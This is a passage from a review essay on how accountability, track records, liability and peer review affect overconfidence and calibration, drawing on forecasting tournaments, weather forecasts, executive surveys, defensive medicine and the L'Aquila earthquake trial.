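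These results suggest that listeners can hold a speaker to account more easily for some expressions of confidence than for others. A stated probability such as 90% is the hardest to disown, a vague word such as "possible" is easier, and posture is easier still. A speaker worried about reputation therefore has reason to express confidence through manner rather than claims, and a sanction aimed only at claims would not deter this. Tenney and colleagues mention that speakers can also avoid accountability by discrediting whoever reports the error.

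### When nobody checks

Vullioud and co-authors proposed in 2017 that expressing confidence works as a commitment. A confident speaker accepts a larger loss of reputation if the claim proves false, and this gives listeners a reason to believe it. In their experiments, confident speakers were more persuasive than hesitant speakers, but lost more trust when both turned out to be wrong.

Committing to a claim in words does little to discourage overconfidence if the error never comes to light. Tenney's participants were given the scores without having to ask or pay for them. Suppose instead that they learn the scores with probability q. In the first experiment, the candidate who boasted in words was chosen 68% of the time before the scores were shown and 40% afterward, so he would be chosen 68 − 28q percent of the time on average. A weak candidate facing an equally weak but modest rival would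 therefore do better to boast unless q was above about 64%. If he could boast through manner alone, he would do better to boast at any q.

Confidence can also make an adviser's errors less likely to be discovered. Sah, Moore and MacCoun reported in 2013 that people rated confident but inaccurate advisers low on credibility when they could see the advisers' records. When the records were unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's record. People who rate chatbot answers without verifying them are in a similar position to the people who didn't see the records, and a later section covers their preference for confident answers.

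### Having to justify a judgment

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to others, can reduce overconfidence before a speaker has said anything, whereas loss of reputation comes after an error.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, gave participants real test-takers' answers to 16 items of a personality questionnaire. Participants then predicted the same test-takers' answers to another 16 items and said how confident they were. Some believed their predictions were anonymous. Others learned, either before or after reading the first set of answers, that they would have to justify their predictions.

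People who knew beforehand that they would be held accountable formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, predicted more accurately and stated more appropriate confidence. Those who found out after reading the evidence did no better than the anonymous group. The early warning therefore seems to have changed how people read the evidence. If they had merely toned down their confidence to look modest, a late warning should have worked as well.

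People who expect questions from an audience whose opinions they don't know look for the objections it might raise, and so pay more attention to conflicting evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, call this process "preemptive self-criticism". Someone who has already formed an impression has less use for such objections, and may put the extra effort into defending that impression.

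Accountability also affects how people judge their own work. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, had 77 students write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and then grade it themselves. Some expected to defend their grades to an accomplished writer in a ten-minute conversation, and others believed their grades were anonymous. On a scale from 1 (F) to 9 (A), the accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.31, roughly a B-minus, and the others 6.82, roughly a B.

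That difference is small and at the edge of statistical significance. Nobody else graded the essays, so the lower grades weren't necessarily more accurate. In the follow-up experiments, the effect came from being identifiable rather than from the prestige of the audience, because being identifiable led students to expect an evaluation and to dwell on their weaknesses.

### When accountability makes judgment worse

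Thinking harder helps only if people think more about relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to make predictions about people from short descriptions. One task was to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some participants also read details that other students had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis a few times a month or was cheerful.

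Useless details pull people's predictions toward the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In this experiment the effect was stronger among accountable participants. They also responded more strongly to additional details that were relevant, so the result can't be explained just by caution about making extreme predictions, which are harder to defend. Accountable participants used more of the information but were no better at telling which parts were useful.

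Dilution makes people use evidence less well, but it would be easy to mistake for a cure for overconfidence. It moves predictions closer to the average, which makes them look more modest and would improve the score of someone whose predictions had been too extreme.

In their 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgments, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Accountability makes little difference to errors that come from missing training, because people can't apply a statistical rule they never learned, however hard they try.

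If any of the other conditions fails, accountability can backfire. Sedikides and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, note that people who know or can guess what the audience thinks often shift toward its view, much as the herding managers in the previous section copied a colleague to look smart. People who have already committed themselves may defend their position more stubbornly. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list defensiveness, further investment in failing projects, and greater susceptibility to reasoning that merely sounds plausible among the documented perverse effects.

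### Judging the reasoning or the result

An audience can hold people to account for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it turned out right (outcome accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in experiments published in 1996. People who expected to explain their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities, but people who expected to be judged on results did not. One likely reason is that expecting to be judged only on results motivates people to be right but does not show them how.

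Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, argue that judging only results punishes analysts for events nobody could have foreseen and rewards careless ones who were lucky. It also invites manipulation. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services. This smoothed the earnings and cost the company money. An analyst could do something similar by taking on more easy questions, or by arguing that a failed forecast was right except for the date.

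Analysts who are judged only on their process can learn to look rigorous and spend their effort on impressing superiors, and a reviewer who shares their assumptions may miss their mistakes. Those who favor outcome accountability add that it protects dissenters, since someone whom colleagues dismiss as sloppy can turn out to be right. The experiments on calibration favor judging the process, but they were short, so participants had little time to learn how to look rigorous.

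Either kind of pressure may also change which errors people make without making them better judges. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling countries that are secretly building nuclear weapons from countries that aren't. They differ only in how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. After a missed threat, criticism would push all three to raise it on less evidence. They would miss fewer weapons programs and accuse more innocent countries, but they would be no better at telling the two kinds of country apart.

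### Limits of short laboratory tasks

In Tenney's experiments, actors played the speakers from a script, so the results describe listeners and can't show whether speakers become less overconfident after losing a partner. The accountability experiments did measure the people under pressure, but the pressure came from expecting to explain themselves, usually once. Neither design follows a person who makes a confident error, is penalized for it and then has to state their confidence again.

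Most of the listeners were also judging strangers, for course credit or a small chance of a prize. Colleagues who have known someone for years can tell unusual assurance from a habitually loud voice, which might make it harder for that person to disown a confident manner. But gossip may favor people who show confidence through their manner, because a listener can repeat a false claim word for word to people who weren't there but would struggle to describe a tone of voice. Tenney and colleagues also expect overconfidence to hurt people more in cultures where norms are strict and deviations are easy to spot.

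Time may matter most. Someone who makes a single batch of predictions about strangers' questionnaires has almost no chance to discover that their 90%-confidence predictions are right only 70% of the time. Forecasters in tournaments lasting months or years can discover this because they see each prediction scored.

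## Field records of forecasters whose predictions are scored

Weather forecasters usually learn within a day or two whether they were right, nobody can dispute the result, and by then they have made the next forecast. In 1950, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score. In 1965, the National Weather Service began including the chance of rain in its public forecasts nationwide. Its 2019 web page *WPC Gridded Medium-Range Forecasts* has monthly charts of the Brier score for rain forecasts four to seven days ahead.

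Few other professionals who make predictions get feedback as fast and clear as weather forecasters do. Comparing their records with those of other professions gives some idea of how scoring affects predictions, although the professions also differ in whom they attract and what they predict.

### Rain and temperature

Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, tested four forecasters at the Weather Service's Denver office, who averaged 26 years of forecasting and almost six years of stating probabilities. Two of them gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature. They first named a temperature that they thought the true figure was equally likely to exceed or fall short of, then repeatedly divided each side into equally likely parts. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45.5% of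 the time, and the 75% ranges 73.5%.

The other two forecasters stated the chance that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width, either 5°F or 9°F. Their probabilities were considerably too high. Long experience with daily feedback therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on every kind of question. But only two people used each method, so the difference may come from the forecasters rather than the method. One of the fixed-width forecasters guessed 1.5°F too low on average, so ranges centered on his guesses would have missed more often.

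Weather forecasters routinely predicted rain, and their record on it was good. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on everyday forecasts and experiments in the United States and concluded that forecasters could state reliable probabilities.

Commercial forecasters have the same fast feedback but a different audience. Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 169,163 forecasts that the Weather Channel published online for 42 places over 14 months, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. When the site gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90% for the same day, it rained about as often as predicted. But when the site gave a 20% chance for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 15% would have carried one on many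 days when the real chance was about 5%.

Bickel and Kim suspect that software caused the bias. The Weather Channel's meteorologists edited descriptions, such as changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. A program then adjusted the probabilities to match, apparently treating all chances below 30% as much the same. Nate Silver gave another reason in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*: viewers resent rain that nobody warned them about, but hardly mind a dry day after a forecast of rain. Bruce Rose of the Weather Channel, who had explained the software to Bickel and Kim, conceded to Silver that an unbiased forecast would probably get the company into trouble.

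Both explanations may be true. If Silver is right, the company became too cautious because viewers got much angrier about unexpected rain than about unexpected dry days. When it forecast a 20% chance of rain, the day stayed dry 94.5% of the time, rather than 80%.

### Political experts

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports the best-known study of forecasters whom nobody was scoring. Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 forecasts, many about events years away, from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living.

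Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) summarize his results in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. The experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 when they forecast long-term outcomes in their own fields. They were overconfident by about 3 points when they forecast short-term outcomes outside their fields. These two sets of forecasts differed in both subject and time span, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in overconfidence came from expertise. But experts were no more accurate in their own fields than people forecasting outside theirs.

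Moore and colleagues point out that the experts in Tetlock's study had no incentive to be accurate, no training in using probabilities, little practice and, perhaps most importantly, no prompt and clear feedback. The study can't show which of these mattered, because the experts lacked all of them at once. The experts may also have had an incentive to make bold predictions, since the media and book publishers like strong claims.

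### Finance executives and stock analysts

Stock market forecasts are as easy to check as temperature forecasts. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys of senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. In each survey, executives predicted the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The two figures make an 80% range.

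The return fell inside the range in 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts, and in only 59% even during the least volatile quarters. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more.

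In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues extended the surveys to 2017 and followed individual executives to see whether they learned. The full set had 14,800 forecasts from more than 2,800 people. Their ranges contained the actual return 31.5% of the time overall, but only 24.0% of the time in the surveys added since mid-2011. The executives' central forecasts averaged about 5%, as did actual returns, but their ranges were too narrow.

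The executives learned very little from their mistakes. After a miss, they made their next range about 2 points wider, starting from an average of 12.3. Even at that rate, they would need about 14 misses to reach the 40.6 points that covered 80% of one-year returns since 1950, and the widening shrank from 3 points after the first miss to zero by the ninth. The quarter of executives who began with the worst calibration widened their ranges by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the best-calibrated quarter.

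Boutros and colleagues show that people would behave roughly this way if they started with a firm but mistaken belief and updated it rationally. A person convinced that the market rarely moves much treats a large move as a fluke. Each year of data also makes the estimate feel better supported, so later surprises change it less. Boutros, Graham and Harvey found in *Managerial Recalibrations* that executives narrowed their ranges after a return fell inside them, even though the ranges were already so narrow that a hit was largely luck. They narrowed their ranges much less after a hit than they widened them after a miss.

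A single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster's 80% range misses one time in five. But a calibrated forecaster would miss in three separate years out of three less than 1% of the time. The executives' results therefore did show signs of overconfidence, and a score that pooled several years would have made them easier to see. The survey did not penalize wrong forecasts, and about half the respondents in the earlier data did not give their names.

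These samples are less informative than their size suggests. Everyone who answers in the same quarter predicts the same number, so one crash can make them all wrong. None of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that contained the following year's return. Usually only 5% to 8% of those invited responded, and they may not be typical. Still, the ranges were too narrow even in calm periods, so bad luck can't explain the whole gap.

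Stock analysts, who predict companies' earnings, have public records that employers take into account. In a 2003 paper, Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik studied about 12,000 analysts who worked at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. More accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their colleagues also did better. For analysts covering companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less and optimism more.

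Optimism is a different error from excessive certainty, so this isn't direct evidence about calibration. But it shows that a clear public record may not keep forecasters accurate if the people who decide their careers also want something other than accuracy. A brokerage earns money when clients buy shares, and a weather channel needs to avoid angering its viewers.

### Three years of geopolitical forecasting

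Moore and colleagues studied a tournament in which every forecaster received scores. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid for it to find better ways of forecasting world events. Volunteers answered questions such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a given date. IARPA chose hard questions that would have unambiguous answers, usually within a year. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked.

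The researchers calculated a Brier score for each question and displayed the rankings on leaderboards. They paid volunteers $150 to $250 for staying the full year and making at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy. Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. On average, they gave the outcome they thought most likely a probability of 65.4%, and it happened 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points. A review of earlier studies found an average overconfidence of 9 points.

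The worst errors came from forecasters who claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made up 7.8% of the total and came true 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Many of the failed forecasts were made early in the forecasting period, when a forecaster had the most to gain from a bold, correct prediction. This fits the theory that contests encourage exaggeration. The Brier score also did little to discourage it, because saying 100% instead of an honest 84% worsens the expected score by only 0.16², or about 0.026.

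The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take a one-hour course or not. The course taught them to check how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to beware of overconfidence. It also gave them a practice test with feedback on their confidence.

| Condition | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
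| Alone, no course | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, course | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no course | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, course | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

*Gaps come from unrounded figures.*

Because participants were randomly assigned to the course and to teams, the differences between rows show the effects of each. The course lowered confidence by about 1.5 points and raised accuracy by less than a point. Its benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Teams mainly raised accuracy, by about 2 points. Their effect on overconfidence was less certain, because the difference between 4.3 and 2.8 among people who did not take the course was not statistically significant.

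Working in teams did not make the forecasters more overconfident, even though status in a group often goes to its most confident members. These teammates never met face to face and did not otherwise work together, so they had less reason to impress one another. The researchers also encouraged them to explain their forecasts and challenge weak arguments. Office colleagues might not do as well without these conditions.

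Forecasters were already well calibrated at the start and showed no visible improvement with practice. Those in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, although this comparison wasn't randomized and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. If repeated scoring had taught them calibration, they should have improved as the scores came in. Perhaps knowing they would be scored was enough to make them careful, or perhaps the tournament attracted careful people.

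Selection could plausibly explain the low overconfidence. Most of the volunteers had a postgraduate degree, and all had completed about two hours of tests and exercises before starting, although age and education only weakly predicted how well people did. Hand-picking the best forecasters doesn't explain the result, because the analysis leaves out the "superforecasters", the top performers whom the organizers put in a separate group from the second year on. Even people who worked alone without the course were overconfident by only 4.3 points, but the study had no unscored group to compare them with.

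### Scores for accuracy or for reasoning

The short laboratory experiments in the previous section favored judging people on their reasoning rather than their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison over ten months in the tournament's fourth year, with 1,850 forecasters and up to 137 questions.

Everyone in the main comparison took a 90-minute course, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups that were judged differently. The outcome group received Brier scores and rankings. The process group received a monthly score out of 100 for how they worked. Half of that score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following links to news stories. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated how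 useful the participants' written explanations were and how well they applied the course. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

*This Brier score runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used earlier. Lower is better.*

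Judging people on results rather than reasoning made the group forecast more accurate. The advantage was much smaller for individual forecasters, and it appeared mainly on questions asked later in the season. On early questions, people did about equally well whichever way they were judged. This timing may explain part of the conflict with the laboratory studies, where people had no chance to try an approach, see it fail and change it.

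The two sets of results also measure different things. The Brier score reflects more than calibration, and Chang and colleagues don't report calibration separately, so the process group may have been just as well calibrated but worse at telling which events would happen. More of its members also dropped out. Among people working alone, 78% of the process group stayed, compared with 86% of those judged on results.

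Within each of the three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were also more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate of the three. Careful forecasters may follow such guidelines and also do other things that the score didn't measure, and rewarding people for following the guidelines doesn't necessarily lead them to do those other things.

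Asking for good explanations did help the people who read them. Readers changed their forecasts more often after explanations from the process group, but the average improvement per change was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Across all groups, 85% of these changes were improvements. The hybrid group came close to the best result on both measures, so its approach is attractive for an organization that wants accurate forecasts and staff who learn from one another.

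Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters judged on results with people who received no feedback. The group forecasts scored 0.282 and 0.411 respectively, a much larger gap than any in the table. But this comparison ran on a separate platform, and the researchers warn that the groups were poorly matched. Also, only the forecasters judged on results had been trained, in a short course.

Training may not account for much of that gap. In the main tournament, the average forecast of people judged on results scored about as well without the course (0.269) as with it (0.277). This is consistent with the earlier finding that training reduces overconfidence, because averaging many forecasts cancels out some individual errors, so a group's score may not reflect an improvement in its members.

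### Features of a useful track record

| Forecasts | Result known after | Regular scores | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver forecasters' 75% temperature ranges | about a day | for rain forecasts | 1.5 |
| Tournament forecasts | 114 days on average, at most | yes, with public rankings | 2.1 |
| Political experts' forecasts | up to many years | no | 12 |
| Executives' 80% stock market ranges | a year | no | 48.5 |

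People tend to be far more overconfident when they give ranges than when they give the probability of an event, which partly explains why the executives look worse here. They are most fairly compared with the Denver forecasters, who also gave ranges and saw an indisputable answer. However, a weather forecaster sees hundreds of results a year, while an executive who answers every survey sees four, for one-year periods that largely overlap.

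Clear outcomes are therefore not enough to teach forecasters calibration. The forecasters with good records made many similar forecasts, learned the results fairly soon and worked where somebody kept score. Language models can make thousands of scored forecasts without waiting for results when they are trained on questions whose answers are already known, as a later section describes.

The audience matters too. The tournament's volunteers had little to gain from pleasing anyone, while analysts and commercial weather forecasters had audiences that wanted something besides accuracy. Such audiences can use a public record to punish overconfidence, but they may prefer to punish forecasters for bad news or unexpected rain.

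These features tend to occur together, and only some of the evidence is causal. Randomized experiments show that a short course reduces overconfidence, and that rewarding accuracy produces better group forecasts than rewarding good working habits. They haven't shown how much scoring itself improves calibration. To test that, researchers would need to have similar people forecast the same events, randomly choose who sees their scores, and measure calibration separately from accuracy.

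## Field studies of liability and peer review

A track record covers many of a forecaster's predictions, but courts and peer reviewers usually judge one claim at a time. Reviewers read a claim before publication, when the author can still change it, while a court hears about one only after someone who was harmed blames the person who made it.

Few researchers have measured whether liability or peer review makes professionals better calibrated. Most have recorded what people do, such as how much they invest, how many tests they order or how strongly they word a conclusion. Readers have to infer how confident those people were.

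### Overconfident chief executives

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act increased the penalties for corporate fraud and made executives certify their companies' financial reports. The act and new stock exchange rules together also required more independent directors on boards and audit committees. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) used these changes to test whether oversight restrains overconfident chief executives.

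They inferred chief executives' confidence from their stock options. A chief executive's job and savings already depend on the company, so a prudent one cashes in valuable options as soon as the rules allow. An executive who keeps them is apparently betting that the shares will rise further. An earlier version of the paper, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), applies this measure to about 22,000 annual observations of companies from 1992 to 2012.

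Before the act, more confident executives spent more on buildings and equipment than others in their industry. Afterwards the link between confidence and spending weakened by about three quarters, or by 63% in comparisons of each company with itself over time. The companies of overconfident executives also became less risky and paid higher dividends. Their profits and market values improved relative to other companies, which suggests that the executives had mostly given up bad projects.

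Companies that already met the act's requirements showed no such change, even though the heavier fraud penalties applied to them too. If fear of prosecution had restrained overconfident executives, those at compliant companies should also have cut back. Oversight by independent directors is therefore the more likely cause, and Banerjee and colleagues interpret the results this way.

The main confound is timing, because the act came soon after technology shares crashed. Options are worth most at companies whose shares have risen, and some of those companies would have cut spending after the crash anyway. However, the results were similar when the researchers measured confidence by how newspapers described each executive.

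Overconfidence, as measured by the options, stayed fairly stable over the years. The executives may have been as optimistic as before but had to persuade more skeptical boards. That would reduce the damage from overconfidence without improving anyone's calibration.

In *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that overconfident executives were more likely to be sued by shareholders and appeared to moderate their behavior afterward. But shareholders often sue after the share price has collapsed, and the collapse alone could make an executive more cautious.

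### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment mainly to guard against lawsuits. It is hard to measure because almost every patient can sue. The US Military Health System is an exception. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used its rules in *Defensive Medicine* to estimate what doctors do when they can't be sued.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
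|---|---|---|
| On active duty | cannot sue | can sue |
| Family member or retiree | can sue | can sue |

If military hospitals treat all their patients less intensively than civilian hospitals do, the difference between the two would be about the same in both rows of the table. Any additional difference among active-duty patients is the estimated effect of immunity from lawsuits.

Patients who choose a civilian hospital may also be sicker, or differ in other ways. Frakes and Gruber therefore studied closures of military base hospitals (their appendix lists 15), which moved some patients to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Care for active-duty patients in the affected areas became about 3% to 4% more intensive, relative to care for other patients.

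The full data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Immunity reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the study. Patients who couldn't sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to the hospital unexpectedly, though they didn't regard this as conclusive.

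The effect could be different elsewhere, because active-duty patients are healthier than the general population and military doctors are more likely to be salaried. Part of the difference could also come from something else that affects only active-duty patients in military hospitals, such as pressure to return them to duty.

Doctors could have ordered the extra tests without becoming less sure of their diagnoses. Suppose a $500 test would catch a disease that does $50,000 of harm if a doctor misses it. The test is worth its cost if the chance of disease is above 1%. If missing the disease would also cost the doctor $50,000 in a lawsuit, a doctor who counts both losses will order the test whenever the chance is above 0.5%. A doctor who puts the chance at 0.7% will then order the test because of the threat of a lawsuit, but the threat doesn't change that estimate, whether or not the estimate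 was well calibrated.

The doctor in this example doesn't pay the $500 either. Insurers, taxpayers and patients pay for most defensive medicine, while the doctor gets the protection. A review also called *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate that the practice cost $55 billion in the United States in 2008, or 2.8% of health spending. It also describes a comparison in which doctors whose hospital costs averaged $39,379 had a 0.3% chance of a malpractice claim each year, while those whose costs averaged $19,725 had a 1.5% chance. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but if spending does prevent claims, doctors have good reason to keep ordering tests that do little for patients.

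Other evidence for defensive medicine is weaker. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* reports that US hospitals admitted more emergency patients with low-risk chest pain where malpractice claims were more common. But both admissions and claims fell between 2008 and 2017, so other changes during that decade could explain some of the association.

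### The L'Aquila earthquake

Doctors can often protect themselves by ordering another test. Scientists who advise the public about earthquakes have no equivalent, so they have to base any warning or reassurance on what they already know.

In April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Small tremors had shaken the region since January, and a stronger one on March 30 had sent frightened residents into the streets. The next day, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought a commission of leading experts to the city. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013) reports that in an hour-long meeting, the experts said that nobody could predict earthquakes, that a major one was unlikely, and that a series of small tremors didn't necessarily lead to a large one.

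Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, was much more reassuring. Before the meeting, he told the media that the tremors posed no danger and were helpful because they released energy. When a journalist prompted him, he encouraged residents to relax with a glass of wine. In a wiretapped phone call, his superior had described the meeting as a "media operation" to reassure the public. During the following week, none of the commission's scientists corrected what officials had said in their name.

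A calibrated statement was possible, since one calculation put the short-term chance of a strong earthquake at about 0.1%, roughly 100 times the usual figure for the region. The Brier score would hardly distinguish this forecast from "no danger", because calling a 0.1% chance zero worsens the expected score by only one millionth. But the difference could matter to a resident deciding where to sleep. Someone willing to spend a night outdoors to avoid a 1-in-2,000 chance of an earthquake would have gone outside after hearing the calibrated forecast, but stayed indoors after hearing De Bernardinis's statement.

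Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. They argued that 29 of the victims would have followed the local custom of sleeping outdoors after medium-sized shocks if the authorities hadn't reassured them. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. Many scientists protested that the court was punishing the experts for failing to predict an earthquake, but The Conversation pointed out that the convictions were for underestimating the risk, not for failing to forecast the event.

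Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that an appeal court cleared the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought both decisions appropriate, because the experts' analysis had been technically correct while the official had played down the risk. Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

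In the end, the courts punished only the man who had made the most overconfident statement. But this took more than six years, and for two of those years, experts elsewhere saw colleagues under a prison sentence for much more cautious statements.

A court also sees a misleading sample of an adviser's claims. If an official said "no danger" during 1,000 series of tremors, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to a major earthquake, the official would be wrong once on average, and only that case would reach a court. An official who said "one chance in a thousand" each time would also have one disaster to explain. Judges can compare what each official said with what that official knew at the time, but they can't work out either official's calibration from a single outcome.

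### Advice and warnings after a prosecution

Scientists expected the L'Aquila verdict to silence advisers. Roger Musson of the British Geological Survey predicted that Italian volcanologists would be reluctant to say anything the next time Vesuvius rumbled. After the acquittals, the seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that researchers didn't want to worry about prosecution when they gave advice. These remarks show that experts were afraid, but they don't show whether experts changed their advice.

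In an earlier Italian case, weather models failed to predict a deadly storm in the province of Vibo Valentia in 2006, and the officials responsible for public safety stood trial for more than three years. Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues (2011), in *The legal status of Uncertainty*, counted the weather alerts that the authorities issued in the meantime.

| Year | Alerts | Heavy-rain events | Alerts minus events | As a share of alerts |
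|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 20 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 40 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 56 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 85 | 65% |

Altamura and colleagues treat the last column as the share of false alerts and argue that officials were protecting themselves against prosecution. Scolobig (2015), in *The dark side of risk and crisis communication*, adds that officials issued alerts whenever rainfall passed an automatic threshold, although the rules let them use their own judgment. Following the threshold gives officials a defense in court, but the public no longer benefits from anything else they know about the risk.

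The evidence for this explanation is thin. Altamura and colleagues say that four years of data are too few for a robust series. The alert system began only in September 2005, so officials may still have been learning to use it. The study includes no comparison with a country or agency that had no trial. The share of false alerts also peaked in 2007 and then fell, although the number of alerts kept rising.

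Subtracting events from alerts assumes that an alert preceded every event. If officials missed some storms, there were more false alerts than this subtraction gives. The figures also can't show whether the additional alerts prevented any misses, which would be the main benefit of caution.

Still, officials had an incentive to issue more alerts. Prosecutors pursued them for disasters they failed to warn about, and nobody went to prison for a false alarm. In 2013 a court sentenced the mayor of Sarno, in southern Italy, to five years for not ordering an evacuation before landslides in 1998. The Weather Channel may have faced similar but milder pressure from its viewers.

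False alarms disrupt residents' days and worry them needlessly. They may also put residents at risk later because, as Scolobig notes, people who have been through many false alarms respond less to the next warning. A legal system that makes every official more cautious can therefore leave the public less safe.

Dividing the work between scientists and officials can reduce this pressure. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026), writing with a task force that included scientists and decision-makers in Italy, propose that scientists state probabilities and officials choose the probability at which to act. Scientists would then be accountable for their calibration, and officials for the threshold they choose. The proposal doesn't protect scientists from a court that treats every disaster as proof of a bad forecast.

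### Peer review before publication

Peer reviewers can challenge a claim while it is still a draft. In 1994, Steven Goodman and co-authors reported on 111 research manuscripts that the medical journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* had accepted. Outside experts who didn't know the study's purpose rated 34 features of the manuscripts on a five-point scale, before and after review and editing.

Of the 34 features, 33 improved. The share of ratings at 3 or above rose by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 11.3), from 75%. The largest gains included the discussion of limitations, the use of confidence intervals and the tone of conclusions, which all affect how certain a paper sounds. The weaker half of the manuscripts improved two to three times as much as the better half.

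The study had no comparison group of manuscripts that were revised without review. Some authors might have improved their papers anyway after a few months away from them, and the journal's editors also worked on the text. The sample left out rejected papers, which authors can submit elsewhere with their claims unchanged.

In a 2014 study, Sally Hopewell and co-authors examined reviewers' requests and compared the first and final versions of 93 reports of randomized trials, all in journals that publish their reviewers' comments. The requests led to relatively few changes, but in 27 cases authors toned down their conclusions to fit the results. Just as often, they added or clarified details about how the trial had assigned patients to treatments and concealed the assignment.

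Reviewers also missed a good deal. In 35 of the 93 reports, for example, the authors didn't explain how they had generated the random assignment. Fifteen of the changes reviewers requested added unplanned analyses. These make chance findings more likely, so a reviewer can also make a paper more overconfident. Reviewers for these journals knew that readers could see their comments, and reviewers whose comments stay private may behave differently. This study, too, had no comparison group of unreviewed papers.

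Both studies measured what authors wrote, and the authors may have stayed as sure as before. Correcting a claim early can still help readers, even if the author learns nothing, because the version they read fits the evidence better.

### Publication decided before the results

Ordinary peer review can also encourage overclaiming. If editors and reviewers prefer striking findings, researchers have reason to leave disappointing studies unpublished or to search their data until something looks significant. Registered Reports remove much of this incentive because the journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers know the results, and commits to publishing the paper whatever they find.

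In a 2021 study, Anne Scheel and co-authors compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

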